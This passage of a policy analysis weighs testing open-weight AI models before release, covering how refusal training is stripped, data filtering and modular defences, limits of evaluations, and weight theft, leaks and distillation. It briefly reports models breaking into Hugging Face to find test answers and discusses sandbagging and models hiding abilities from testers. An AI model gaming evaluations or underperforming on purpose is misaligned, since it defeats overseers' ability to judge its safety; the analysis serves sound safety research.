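| Measured lag | T in months | Net result of testing (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| General ability in 2026, lenient rule | 4 | −0.8 |
| Short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 | −0.8 |
| Hacking tasks, Lyptus Research | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| General ability in 2026, strict rule | 6 | −0.2 |
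| Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 | −0.2 to +0.1 |
| Simulated network, GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| AISI's hacking tests in 2025 | 6 to 10 | −0.2 to +1.0 |

The damage, the odds and the price of the test are invented, so this example doesn't show that testing is barely worthwhile. If the monthly damage were 20 million dollars instead of 10, the break-even lag would fall to 3.3 months and testing would pay for itself at every lag in the table. If the chance of a hidden capability were 2.5% instead of 5%, the break-even lag would rise to 13.3 months and testing would pay for itself at none of them. Researchers know the actual lag to within a factor of two or three, but they know far less about the other numbers.

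The risk of biological weapons could justify much more testing. At the LessWrong estimate of about 100,000 expected deaths a year, a model released only four months before an equally capable one would account for about 33,000 of them, so almost any test would be worth its cost. Even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the release would account for about 330 deaths.

The lags in the table approximate T only for a company with one of the best closed models that is thinking of publishing the weights. For a developer that already competes among open models, T is the time until another open model matches its own, which is usually shorter. In Epoch's data, DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on December 1, 2025 with a score of 146.5, and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 passed it 57 days later with 148.2. With T at 1.9 months, testing leads to a loss of 1.4 million dollars in the example.

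### T depends on the other developers

This last result gives every open developer an excuse. DeepSeek can point to Moonshot, Moonshot can point to Z.ai, and each can truthfully say its own release matters for only a few weeks. The excuse depends on the situation Özcan and colleagues describe, where one company can judge a model too dangerous to publish and another can publish its equal with minimal evaluation. T is short partly because no one requires the next developer to test its model.

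Suppose three companies are about to publish equally capable models, two months apart, and no fourth is expected soon. Testing the first model would prevent an expected 0.6 million dollars of harm but cost 2 million, so the first company does not test. The second company does not test either, for the same reason. Testing the third model would prevent 20 months of harm, worth 6 million dollars, if the capability were not already public. Since it is, the test would prevent nothing.

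If a rule required all three companies to test and share their results, a problem found by the first would keep all three models off the market until they were safe. The rule would prevent $7.2 million of expected harm and cost $6 million in testing. If the companies didn't share results and each test had an independent 60% chance of finding the problem, all three would find it only 22% of the time. The rule would then prevent about $3.1 million of expected harm, roughly half of what it costs.

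The rule would prevent even less harm if it did not cover every company. If a fourth developer in another country published an equal model in the sixth month, the three tests with shared results would prevent only $1.8 million of harm.

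## Whether safety training survives in public weights

The argument for stricter testing relies on the claim that anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its safeguards quickly and cheaply. If developers could build in safeguards that survived modification, publishing a capable model would be much less risky, and the case for treating open releases differently would weaken. Refusal training does not provide such safeguards. The most promising alternatives keep dangerous knowledge out of the published weights.

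### How easily refusals come off

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested altered versions of open-weight models. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Financial Times article as republished by The Irish Times, reports that the Financial Times removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes with a publicly available tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions that the original had refused, including one about the lethal dose of a poison. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about a chemical attack, wrote code for stealing credit card details and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

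The tests show that the altered models no longer refused, but not how much their answers would have helped an attacker. Some answers, such as a poison's lethal dose, are already in reference books and would have helped little. How dangerous an altered model is depends on what the original learned.

The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 altered models with it since its release in 2025, and that users had downloaded these models 13 million times. Both figures are his own. The number of downloads is also a poor measure of the number of users, since one person or automated system can download the same file many times. Many users probably just want a model that doesn't refuse harmless requests. The number of altered models is easier to believe, since CBS News found more than 8,000 in its search of Hugging Face, and Casper and colleagues also describe thousands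 of text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

Google told the Financial Times that all open models face this problem and that it evaluates its own before launch. The problem is not new. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing. It also cites Qi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A clinic that fine-tunes a model on its own letters could therefore accidentally weaken the model's refusals.

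Hosted models can have the same weakness. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. But the developer of a hosted model can inspect the training data that customers submit.

### Attempts to make safeguards harder to remove

Researchers have tried two main ways to strengthen the safeguards in a finished model. In unlearning, they train the model further to erase its knowledge of a dangerous subject. In tamper-resistant training, they try to make the safeguards survive later fine-tuning, often by simulating attacks during training.

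The inventors of these methods often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but other researchers have usually broken them much sooner. Casper and colleagues know of no defence that lasted more than several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outsiders tested it, where a step is one update of the weights. The longer-lasting defences tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The UK AI Security Institute says that attackers can undo current methods in minutes with dozens of examples.

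Tse and colleagues cite work in which leading unlearning methods failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. They also warn that the usual evaluations can overstate a safeguard's durability. One reason is that an inventor tends to test a defence against the kinds of attack it was built for, while a real attacker can try anything.

Safety training probably suppresses knowledge without removing it. Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and typically adds a thin "wrapper" over them. An attacker then only has to remove the wrapper, which takes little data because the model already knows the subject. If the model never learned the subject, the attacker has to teach it, which takes good training material as well as computing power.

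### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

Developers can avoid teaching a subject by filtering the pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns. The most thorough public test of this for open weights is by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. (Kyle O'Brien, its first author, is not the O'Brien who co-wrote *Deployment Corrections*.)

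The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, the researchers compiled a list of terms common in papers on dangerous biology and flagged any document that contained at least two. The stronger filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text and 9% of the text in a shorter final phase. A milder version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final phase and kept many of the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

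To measure what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the original test, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone and, in a second version, hid the options.

The filtered models did no better than chance on the version without options. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not visibly drop. The team then attacked all the models by fine-tuning them on biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid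 the added defences.

In their main comparison, O'Brien and colleagues used a defence called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material. They left out a prominent tamper-resistant method because, in earlier checks, it had failed under fine-tuning and made the model less fluent.

The resistance is large compared with other defences but modest in absolute terms, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, so an attacker could afford to train ten times longer. Finding suitable training data is probably harder. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and they are only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Teaching a model how to make a real weapon would require experts, and a group that has such experts gains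 less from the model. But Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether the difficulty of obtaining data would hold attackers back much.

### When the user supplies the missing knowledge

Filtering also fails if the user puts the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, choosing ones that non-experts would find difficult without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstracts. Circuit breaking prevented this, and a model with both defences withstood a wider range of attacks than a model with either alone. But no model withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the abstract.

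O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is reasonable for a single fact in a single abstract, but less convincing for a project that draws on hundreds of papers, where much of the difficulty is knowing which ones matter. Human experts search the literature better than beginners do, and Casper and colleagues think the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be a worse assistant than an unfiltered one, though they knew of no direct test of this on large models.

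The limit on prompt length, which Sanfilippo counts on, offers no protection for simple questions, since one abstract was enough.

### Follow-up work on filtering

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering training data became more effective as models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, despite the worry that larger models might learn a forbidden subject from the little that remains. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The model filtered by words and phrases scored around chance on two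 medical exams, with a slight loss in biology and none in other subjects.

Rathi and Radford also tested an objection that Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised in the Financial Times article, that models trained without dangerous material might be "naive" and fail to notice malicious requests. They trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical words refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The model trained on data filtered by document did badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The result matters most for hosted models and careful users, since a misuser who has the weights can remove these refusals like any others.

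In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added a second defence to filtering. They removed the fifth of the training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed text for one step that made the model worse at predicting that text. They then measured how much medical text an attacker needed before the model predicted new medical papers as well as an unfiltered model did. For a model of about one billion parameters, the attacker needed 2.09 million tokens, compared with 0.10 million after filtering alone. The advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, from three times in the smallest model to twenty times in the largest, with little loss of general ability.

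The figure for filtering alone, about 75,000 words, is surprisingly low, given that the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 305 million tokens. Much of the gap probably comes from what each study measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer the WMDP questions. The studies also differ in subject and model size, so comparisons within each study are more reliable than any absolute number of tokens. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering outlasts defences added after training, and Rathi and Radford found that it outlasts unlearning. Glarou and Jaggi did not compare filtering with unlearning. They tried unlearning only on models trained on filtered data, where it raised the amount of text an attacker needed by 34% to 47%.

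These models are all far smaller than the leading ones. In the best-known attempt at a larger scale, OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data of its open-weight gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues report that the company's own researchers found the filtering ineffective. They suspect that results depend on the details of the filter, which developers seldom publish.

### Modules that the developer can remove

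Filtering takes dangerous knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers. To serve them too, a developer would have to train a second, unfiltered model at enormous cost. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get both versions from one training run. The method, developed by the company AE Studio with Anthropic, is called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM).

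GRAM adds small groups of neurons, called modules, to each layer of the model, with one module for each sensitive subject. The model learns from general text in the usual way. When it trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, but the general weights learn from only some of the batches (half in the main experiment). Virology knowledge therefore collects mostly in its own module. The developer could delete that module, publish the rest, and keep the complete model on its servers for approved laboratories.

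Roland and colleagues trained an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. Deleting a module removed its subject about as well as filtering the training data did, and hardly affected general performance. They then tried to restore the deleted subjects by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. With their module method, GRAM, the subjects were roughly as hard to restore as with filtering, while an unlearning method lost most of its effect. The results were similar at seven model sizes up to five billion parameters, and the difference between having a module and lacking it grew with size.

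GRAM may also work better than filtering when labels are imperfect, as they will be for any developer sorting trillions of words. When half the training text was unlabelled, filtering left the model about as good at the forbidden subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for GRAM. Roland and colleagues suggest that once a module has started to specialise, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

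This evidence of durability comes from GRAM's inventors, and outside tests of earlier methods found much less tamper resistance than claimed. The half-million-token attack was also small compared with the 305 million tokens used in *Deep Ignorance*, and Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data could partly restore the knowledge, as with filtering. They did not test how well the separation lasts when a developer turns the model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says that the company has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so. In a July post for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned the research as a possible way to make open weights safer, though GRAM's developers have not tried it at the scale of the leading models.

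### Why biology is easier to leave out than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the training documents. Specialist virology fits this description, since a model can write a contract, translate a letter or explain photosynthesis without having read about techniques for altering a dangerous virus. But in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, removing medicine also did some damage to biology, the nearest subject. Casper and colleagues also cite work in which filtering a narrower scientific topic did not produce durable safeguards.

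Filtering is much less suited to general tendencies and skills. When other researchers removed toxic text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues think this is because toxic writing takes no rare knowledge. The same probably applies to the abusive stories in the Financial Times test, which a model can write by combining ordinary abilities.

If filtering works at full scale, it would weaken but not remove the case for strict testing of open models in biology. In the worked example, testing an open model was no longer worthwhile once the chance of a hidden dangerous capability fell below about 1.4%. To reach that point, filtering would have to cut the original 5% chance by nearly three-quarters. The developer would also need some test to find out whether the filter had worked, as the gpt-oss case shows.

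Hacking is a harder case because it depends on the same skills as ordinary programming. To repair a flaw, a programmer has to read unfamiliar code, find the error and run code to check it, and an attacker does nearly all of this too. If a developer deleted tutorials on breaking into networks from the training data, the model would still learn how software fails from millions of ordinary programs and bug reports. Deleting those too would ruin the model as a coding assistant, which is a large part of what companies pay for. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem, and Anthropic says that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

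Roland and colleagues did not test whether deleting GRAM's cybersecurity module made the model worse at breaking into a system. They left general computer code in the core of the model, trained the module on academic papers about cybersecurity, and measured how well the model predicted such papers without the module.

Attackers can also supply missing information more easily in hacking than in biology. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 could turn newly published security fixes into working attacks, using the fixes to locate the flaws. Filtering the training data could not have removed this information, because the fixes did not exist when the model was trained. An attacker can also run the code and give the model any error messages, whereas someone trying to make a virus needs a laboratory to test whether it works.

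## What tests before release can and cannot show

Most safeguards in published weights can be removed, so a developer has to judge a release by what the model could do without them, which only testing can reveal. More testing usually finds more danger, which is the assumption behind the case for stricter testing, but it cannot prove that no danger is left. Some tests also overstate the danger, because a high score on questions about weapons does not show that the model would help someone build one.

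### Why prompting finds only a minimum

A tester who asks a model for help with a dangerous task tries many prompts and records the best result. A user may write a better prompt the next day, so the recorded result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Let A be the set of methods that testers tried, B the larger set that users might try, and s(m) the score the model reaches with method m. Then

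highest s(m) in A ≤ highest s(m) in B

Adding a method to A can raise the left side but never lower it. Testers cannot close the gap by trying everything. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* that there are far more possible 20-token prompts than particles in the known universe. Once the weights are public, B also includes every alteration of the model, and a tester who only writes prompts has tried none of those.

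Che and colleagues measured how much prompt-only tests miss. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, to suppress its knowledge of the biology covered by WMDP-Bio, the multiple-choice test that the *Deep Ignorance* team also used. This produced 65 models at different stages of unlearning. They attacked each one with five methods that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model, for instance by deleting weights, disturbing its internal activity or fine-tuning it.

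The table shows the percentage of WMDP-Bio questions that the original model and three of the altered models answered correctly. Guessing would score 25%. The last column is a separate score out of ten for written answers.

| Model | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack | Quality of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
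| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting left almost all of the knowledge in the model, and fine-tuning on at most 128 examples recovered it. A tester who only wrote prompts would have concluded that the knowledge had been removed. The one method that resisted tampering left the model barely able to write.

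On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack. AISI then tried its own prompt attack, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 models. Fine-tuning therefore gives a fairly cautious estimate of what future prompts might achieve, so it is useful for testing hosted models too. But all 65 models derive from one small model, so larger ones may behave differently. A tampering test also gives only a lower bound on what attackers can achieve, because someone with better data or more patience may get further.

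### The tests on gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most detailed published test of this kind before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, could collect specialist data and had several million dollars for computing, but could not train such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning tools, which reward a model for successful answers.

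Researchers retrained an open-weight model by rewarding it for complying with harmful requests. It then almost never refused, and it kept its general ability. On a test of long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, experts score about 20%. The released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts. A developer that tested only the released version would have recorded the zero and missed what the model could do once it stopped refusing.

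For the biology version, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it public and private sets of biology questions. They also had it look for errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols. For the hacking version, they used 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately weak program to retrieve hidden text. They blocked websites that published the solutions.

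Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety policy requires stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The table combines Wallace and colleagues' results with those in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

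| Test | Human score for comparison | gpt-oss after harmful training |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on biological threats | About 20% (experts) | Above the experts, and level with the other open models |
| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 63% (strong expert), 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| Finding errors in published protocols | 42% (median expert) | Below the median expert |
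| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (strong expert) | Below the strong expert, but ahead of the other open models |
| Professional hacking challenges | None | 3 points below o3 |
| Simulated networks | None, though a professional should solve them all | No network completed without hints |

The hacking training made little difference, and on the professional challenges the improvement was within the margin of error. The model had not been refusing these tasks before the training, and it rarely used the browser. It failed mostly because it managed time poorly, used tools clumsily and gave up too early. These weaknesses affect long tasks in general, so someone who builds better software around the model might improve its hacking without teaching it anything about security.

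Before OpenAI decided whether to publish gpt-oss, its internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. The company also concluded that publication would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the retrained one. Wallace and colleagues say that their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

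The second answer depended partly on timing. At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, which the retrained gpt-oss beat by 3 to 5 points on tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the testing, and OpenAI found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. This lowered the estimated added risk, although gpt-oss had not changed.

The comparison was biased against gpt-oss in one respect, because the researchers fine-tuned only their own model for harm. If they had trained the rival models the same way, those models would probably have scored higher, and gpt-oss would have appeared to add even less harmful capability.

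### Criticism from outside reviewers

Three outside reviewers commented on the method before release: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. For example, it added training data on debugging protocols, and it wrote the test on unpublished protocols because answers to the published ones might already be online.

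METR (2025) later published its own account of the review. OpenAI had limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI approved the text of the account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft. METR says its conclusions did not change.

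METR's main remaining concern is that OpenAI has not published the scores that would put a model at the High level. When METR pressed for them, the company replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them or the reasoning behind them. Outsiders can check much of how OpenAI trained the model, but not which result would have stopped the release. METR would prefer developers to publish thresholds and not rewrite them for each new model.

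This matters particularly because o3 had already beaten the expert scores on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, the test on published protocols, so much of the case for keeping o3 below High rested on it. One reviewer recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the other tests missed. o3 also scored below the strong expert on the newer test, which supports OpenAI's case. But if a model improved only at spotting errors in protocols, OpenAI could soon lose its main evidence.

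The choice of assumed attacker also limits what a test can show. METR notes that it did not have to consider attackers with more resources, such as a biology start-up that heavily retrains the model for legitimate research and then publishes its version. The well-resourced groups that Tse and colleagues list would also fall outside OpenAI's assumptions. Zhang argues that developers should state such assumptions before testing, as medical researchers register a trial's design in advance.

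### Harmful tasks that rarely succeed

A test can also miss a dangerous ability when the model succeeds only occasionally. If a model completes a harmful task in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails all n attempts is 0.99^n.

| Attempts | Chance of no success | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 63.4% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 95.1% |
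| 500 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

If a model can do a task in about 1% of attempts, testers who make ten attempts will miss the ability about nine times in ten. If users then make 500 attempts between them, at least one will almost certainly succeed.

By the same arithmetic, a run of failures proves little. After ten failures in ten attempts, testers can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below 26%. OpenAI ran 30 trials in each of its simulated-network tests. If all 30 fail, the true rate could still be as high as 9.5%. To rule out a rate above 1%, testers need about 300 failures in a row.

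An attacker with open weights can make many attempts unnoticed. At the prices AISI used, 500 attempts at its simulated corporate network with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $600, which many criminals could afford.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. If a model fails because it lacks some piece of knowledge, it may fail on every attempt. Wallace and colleagues allow for this with a formula in which p is the success rate for one attempt, k is the number of attempts and α measures how far the attempts repeat each other:

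chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

A task with a 1% success rate needs 138 attempts for a 75% chance of success when α is 1, meaning the attempts are independent, and about 470 when α is 0.8. Wallace and colleagues fitted the formula to gpt-oss and estimated that it would need 367 attempts per task to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. They think well-resourced attackers could manage this when searching open-source code on their own machines, but that needing so many attempts would deter people who have to stay unnoticed on someone else's live system. Repeated attempts also help much less in biology, where every failure may use up materials and days of work.

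Testers can find some rare successes with less testing by dividing a task into steps. Suppose a task has four steps and the model completes each one 32% of the time, so it finishes the whole task in about 1% of attempts. Ten trials of each step have about a 92% chance of producing at least one success on every step, while ten trials of the whole task have about a 10% chance of producing a success. This works only if testers know the steps and can set up the later ones even if the model hasn't completed the earlier ones.

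### Why a result goes out of date

A test measures what a model can do with the methods available at the time, but after release people find better ways to use the same weights. OpenAI's own figures for gpt-oss-120b show how much the method matters. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model answered 56% of the questions correctly at its lowest reasoning setting, when it thinks only briefly before answering, and 96% at its highest. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, its score rose from 5% to 15% between the same settings, and to 19% when it could also use tools.

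OpenAI built these settings into gpt-oss and tested for danger at the highest one, so its tests covered this gain. Models published before long reasoning became common had no such setting, and their developers could not have tested for the gain. Casper and colleagues' warning about further training and longer reasoning applies to these older models. Casper and colleagues call such hidden potential a "capability overhang" and say researchers do not understand it well for open-weight models.

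Wallace and colleagues suggest that others might improve on their results by building software that divides a long task among several copies of the model, adding specialist hacking programs, or training the model on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. But in their own tests, asking the model the same biology question many times and taking the most common answer did not help, and none of the additional methods they tried for hacking raised scores by more than four percentage points. Later gains are therefore likely but will vary in size, and a developer cannot assume that every new technique will make an old model dangerous.

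### Models that can tell they are in a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. The models that broke into Hugging Face to find a test's answers were trying to score well. Deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging, would be worse in a safety test because it would make a model look safer than it is.

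Fine-tuning can reveal some abilities that a model does not show by default. Casper and colleagues cite several examples, including work on "password-locked" models, which researchers built to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a particular password. This is another reason to fine-tune a model before publishing it, even if testers already have prompts that get round its refusals. But the researchers hid these abilities themselves and knew what to look for. It might be harder to draw out an ability that a model had learned to hide by itself, especially if the testers had no good examples of the task to train it on.

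### From test scores to real help

Most biology tests use harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work. A model that answers them well may still not enable an untrained person to do that work, because the person has to ask the right questions, notice when the model is wrong and learn to handle cells and equipment.

Researchers can directly measure how much a model helps novices by giving it to some, withholding it from others and comparing how they do in a laboratory. Few such studies exist because they need volunteers, laboratory space and supervision. A randomised laboratory trial published in 2026, with 153 participants, found no significant difference on its primary measure. This is a reason not to treat a model outscoring experts as proof that it would help an amateur make a weapon.

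The trial is weaker evidence that models do not help. Suppose it had two equal groups and 10% of the novices without a model completed the task. If access to a model doubled that to 20%, a trial of this size would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. The trial also used models from mid-2025, around the time of gpt-oss, so it provides little reassurance about the much stronger models of late 2026. Developers have usually published better models by the time researchers finish a trial of this kind.

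### What a pass and a fail justify

Extending the worked example shows how much a test result should change a developer's mind. If 1,000 models each have a 5% chance of a dangerous capability, about 50 will have one. The test finds 30 of these and misses 20. If it also raises a false alarm for 10% of the harmless models, which is plausible for a test that relies on stand-in questions, another 95 models fail.

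| Result | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Chance that the model is dangerous | Expected loss if hosted | Expected loss if published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 30 | 95 | 24% | $2.4 million | $57.6 million |
| Pass | 20 | 855 | 2.3% | $0.2 million | $5.5 million |

A pass cuts the risk by more than half, but the developer can only say that testers with certain methods and a certain budget did not find the capability. Publishing is reasonable if the benefits of the release outweigh the remaining expected loss. Passing a longer or better test would lower that loss further. This limited assurance is becoming harder to obtain for the most capable models. Zhang quotes Anthropic's February 2026 warning about Claude Opus 4.6 that ruling out the next capability threshold "may soon be difficult or impossible" with current methods.

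In this example, three out of four models that fail are harmless, so a fail does not prove that a model is dangerous. It still justifies holding back the weights while testers investigate, because the developer can release them later but cannot recall them after release.

Developers also need a safety margin, so that a model that barely passes does not become dangerous soon after release. The lower thresholds that Tse and colleagues want for open weights would provide one. Suppose, as an invented example, that experts consider a model dangerous once it can find the errors in 50% of a set of laboratory protocols. The test may be wrong by 5 points in either direction, and testers expect better tools to add 8 points to the model's score before somebody else publishes an equally capable model. The developer should then publish the weights only if the model scores below 37% after worst-case fine-tuning.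 If it hosts the model instead, it can test again as tools improve and restrict access if necessary, so it needs to allow only for the test's error and could accept any score below 45%.

The 8 points are the hardest part to estimate. Developers could measure them instead of guessing by retesting their older open-weight models whenever a new method appears and publishing how much the scores rose.

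## How closed models escape through theft, leaks and distillation

Restricting a hosted model after launch works only while nobody else has a copy. Someone the developer trusted with the weights may pass them on, and a hacker or spy may steal them. A rival can also reproduce part of a model's ability without seeing the weights, by training its own model on the original's answers. In each case the developer can still shut down its own service, but others can keep using what they copied.

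### Leaks by people who had permission

In February 2023 Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA language model to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later someone posted a file-sharing link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta asked hosting sites to delete copies but kept approving researchers. Within days the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published free software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, so people no longer needed a server to use it. In June two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to ask how the company had assessed the risk. The next month Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2.

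Vetting works much better with few recipients than with many. If each approved recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak is about 2% with 20 recipients and 63% with 1,000.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called miqu to Hugging Face, and people noticed that its answers closely resembled those of models from the French company Mistral. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked version of an older Mistral model. A watermark may show a developer which customer to drop or sue, and may deter other employees from leaking, but it doesn't help retrieve a leaked file. Mensch didn't insist that the uploader delete the file, and suggested that they might credit Mistral.

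Meta and Mistral had both put their model weights on other people's computers. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers avoids this danger, though some of its staff can still copy them.

### Theft of the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, sets out what it would take to prevent theft. It lists 38 methods of attack and defines five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably keep out.

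| RAND level | Attacker it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
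| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train is worth a level 4 attack to steal, and for some governments it is worth a level 5 attack. Nevo and colleagues thought that achieving security against level 5 attacks would take years and require help from national security agencies.

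One simple defence is to cap how fast data can leave the servers that hold a model's weights. The weights of a leading model fill a very large file, so a cap makes them slow to steal. If the file is one terabyte and the cap is 10 megabytes a second, a thief needs about 28 hours to copy it, and security staff have that long to notice.

Anthropic introduced a limit of this kind in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, as one of more than 100 security controls. It said the controls should stop criminal groups, but did not claim they would stop its most sophisticated insiders or states that specifically targeted the company. This is roughly RAND's third security level, without protection against some insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses RAND's levels to recommend how well the company should protect a model with a given dangerous ability. These recommended levels are targets, and outsiders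 have little way of telling which level a company has reached. OpenAI, for instance, encrypted the prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion only after the incident.

No developer seems to have confirmed the theft of a leading model's weights, but a company may fail to notice a theft or prefer not to announce it. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of the company's technology, though not from the systems where it builds its models. The public learned of this more than a year later, from Metz's New York Times article *A Hacker Stole OpenAI Secrets*.

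A state that stole a model would also have reason to keep the theft secret and use the model alone. Ordinary criminals would not get the weights, so the harm would be less widespread than after a leak. However, the developer might never learn that it could no longer recall the model.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the answers of another, the teacher, so it requires no break-in. The student's developer sends the teacher a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains the student to produce them token by token. If the student gave probability p to the token that the teacher wrote next, its error is −ln p. Training adjusts the student's weights to raise p, and the error falls from 2.3 at p = 0.1 to 0.7 at p = 0.5. After enough examples the student answers much as the teacher would, including on questions the developer never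 sent to the teacher.

Companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, a practice Anthropic calls legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It objects to rivals who covertly distil its models against its terms.

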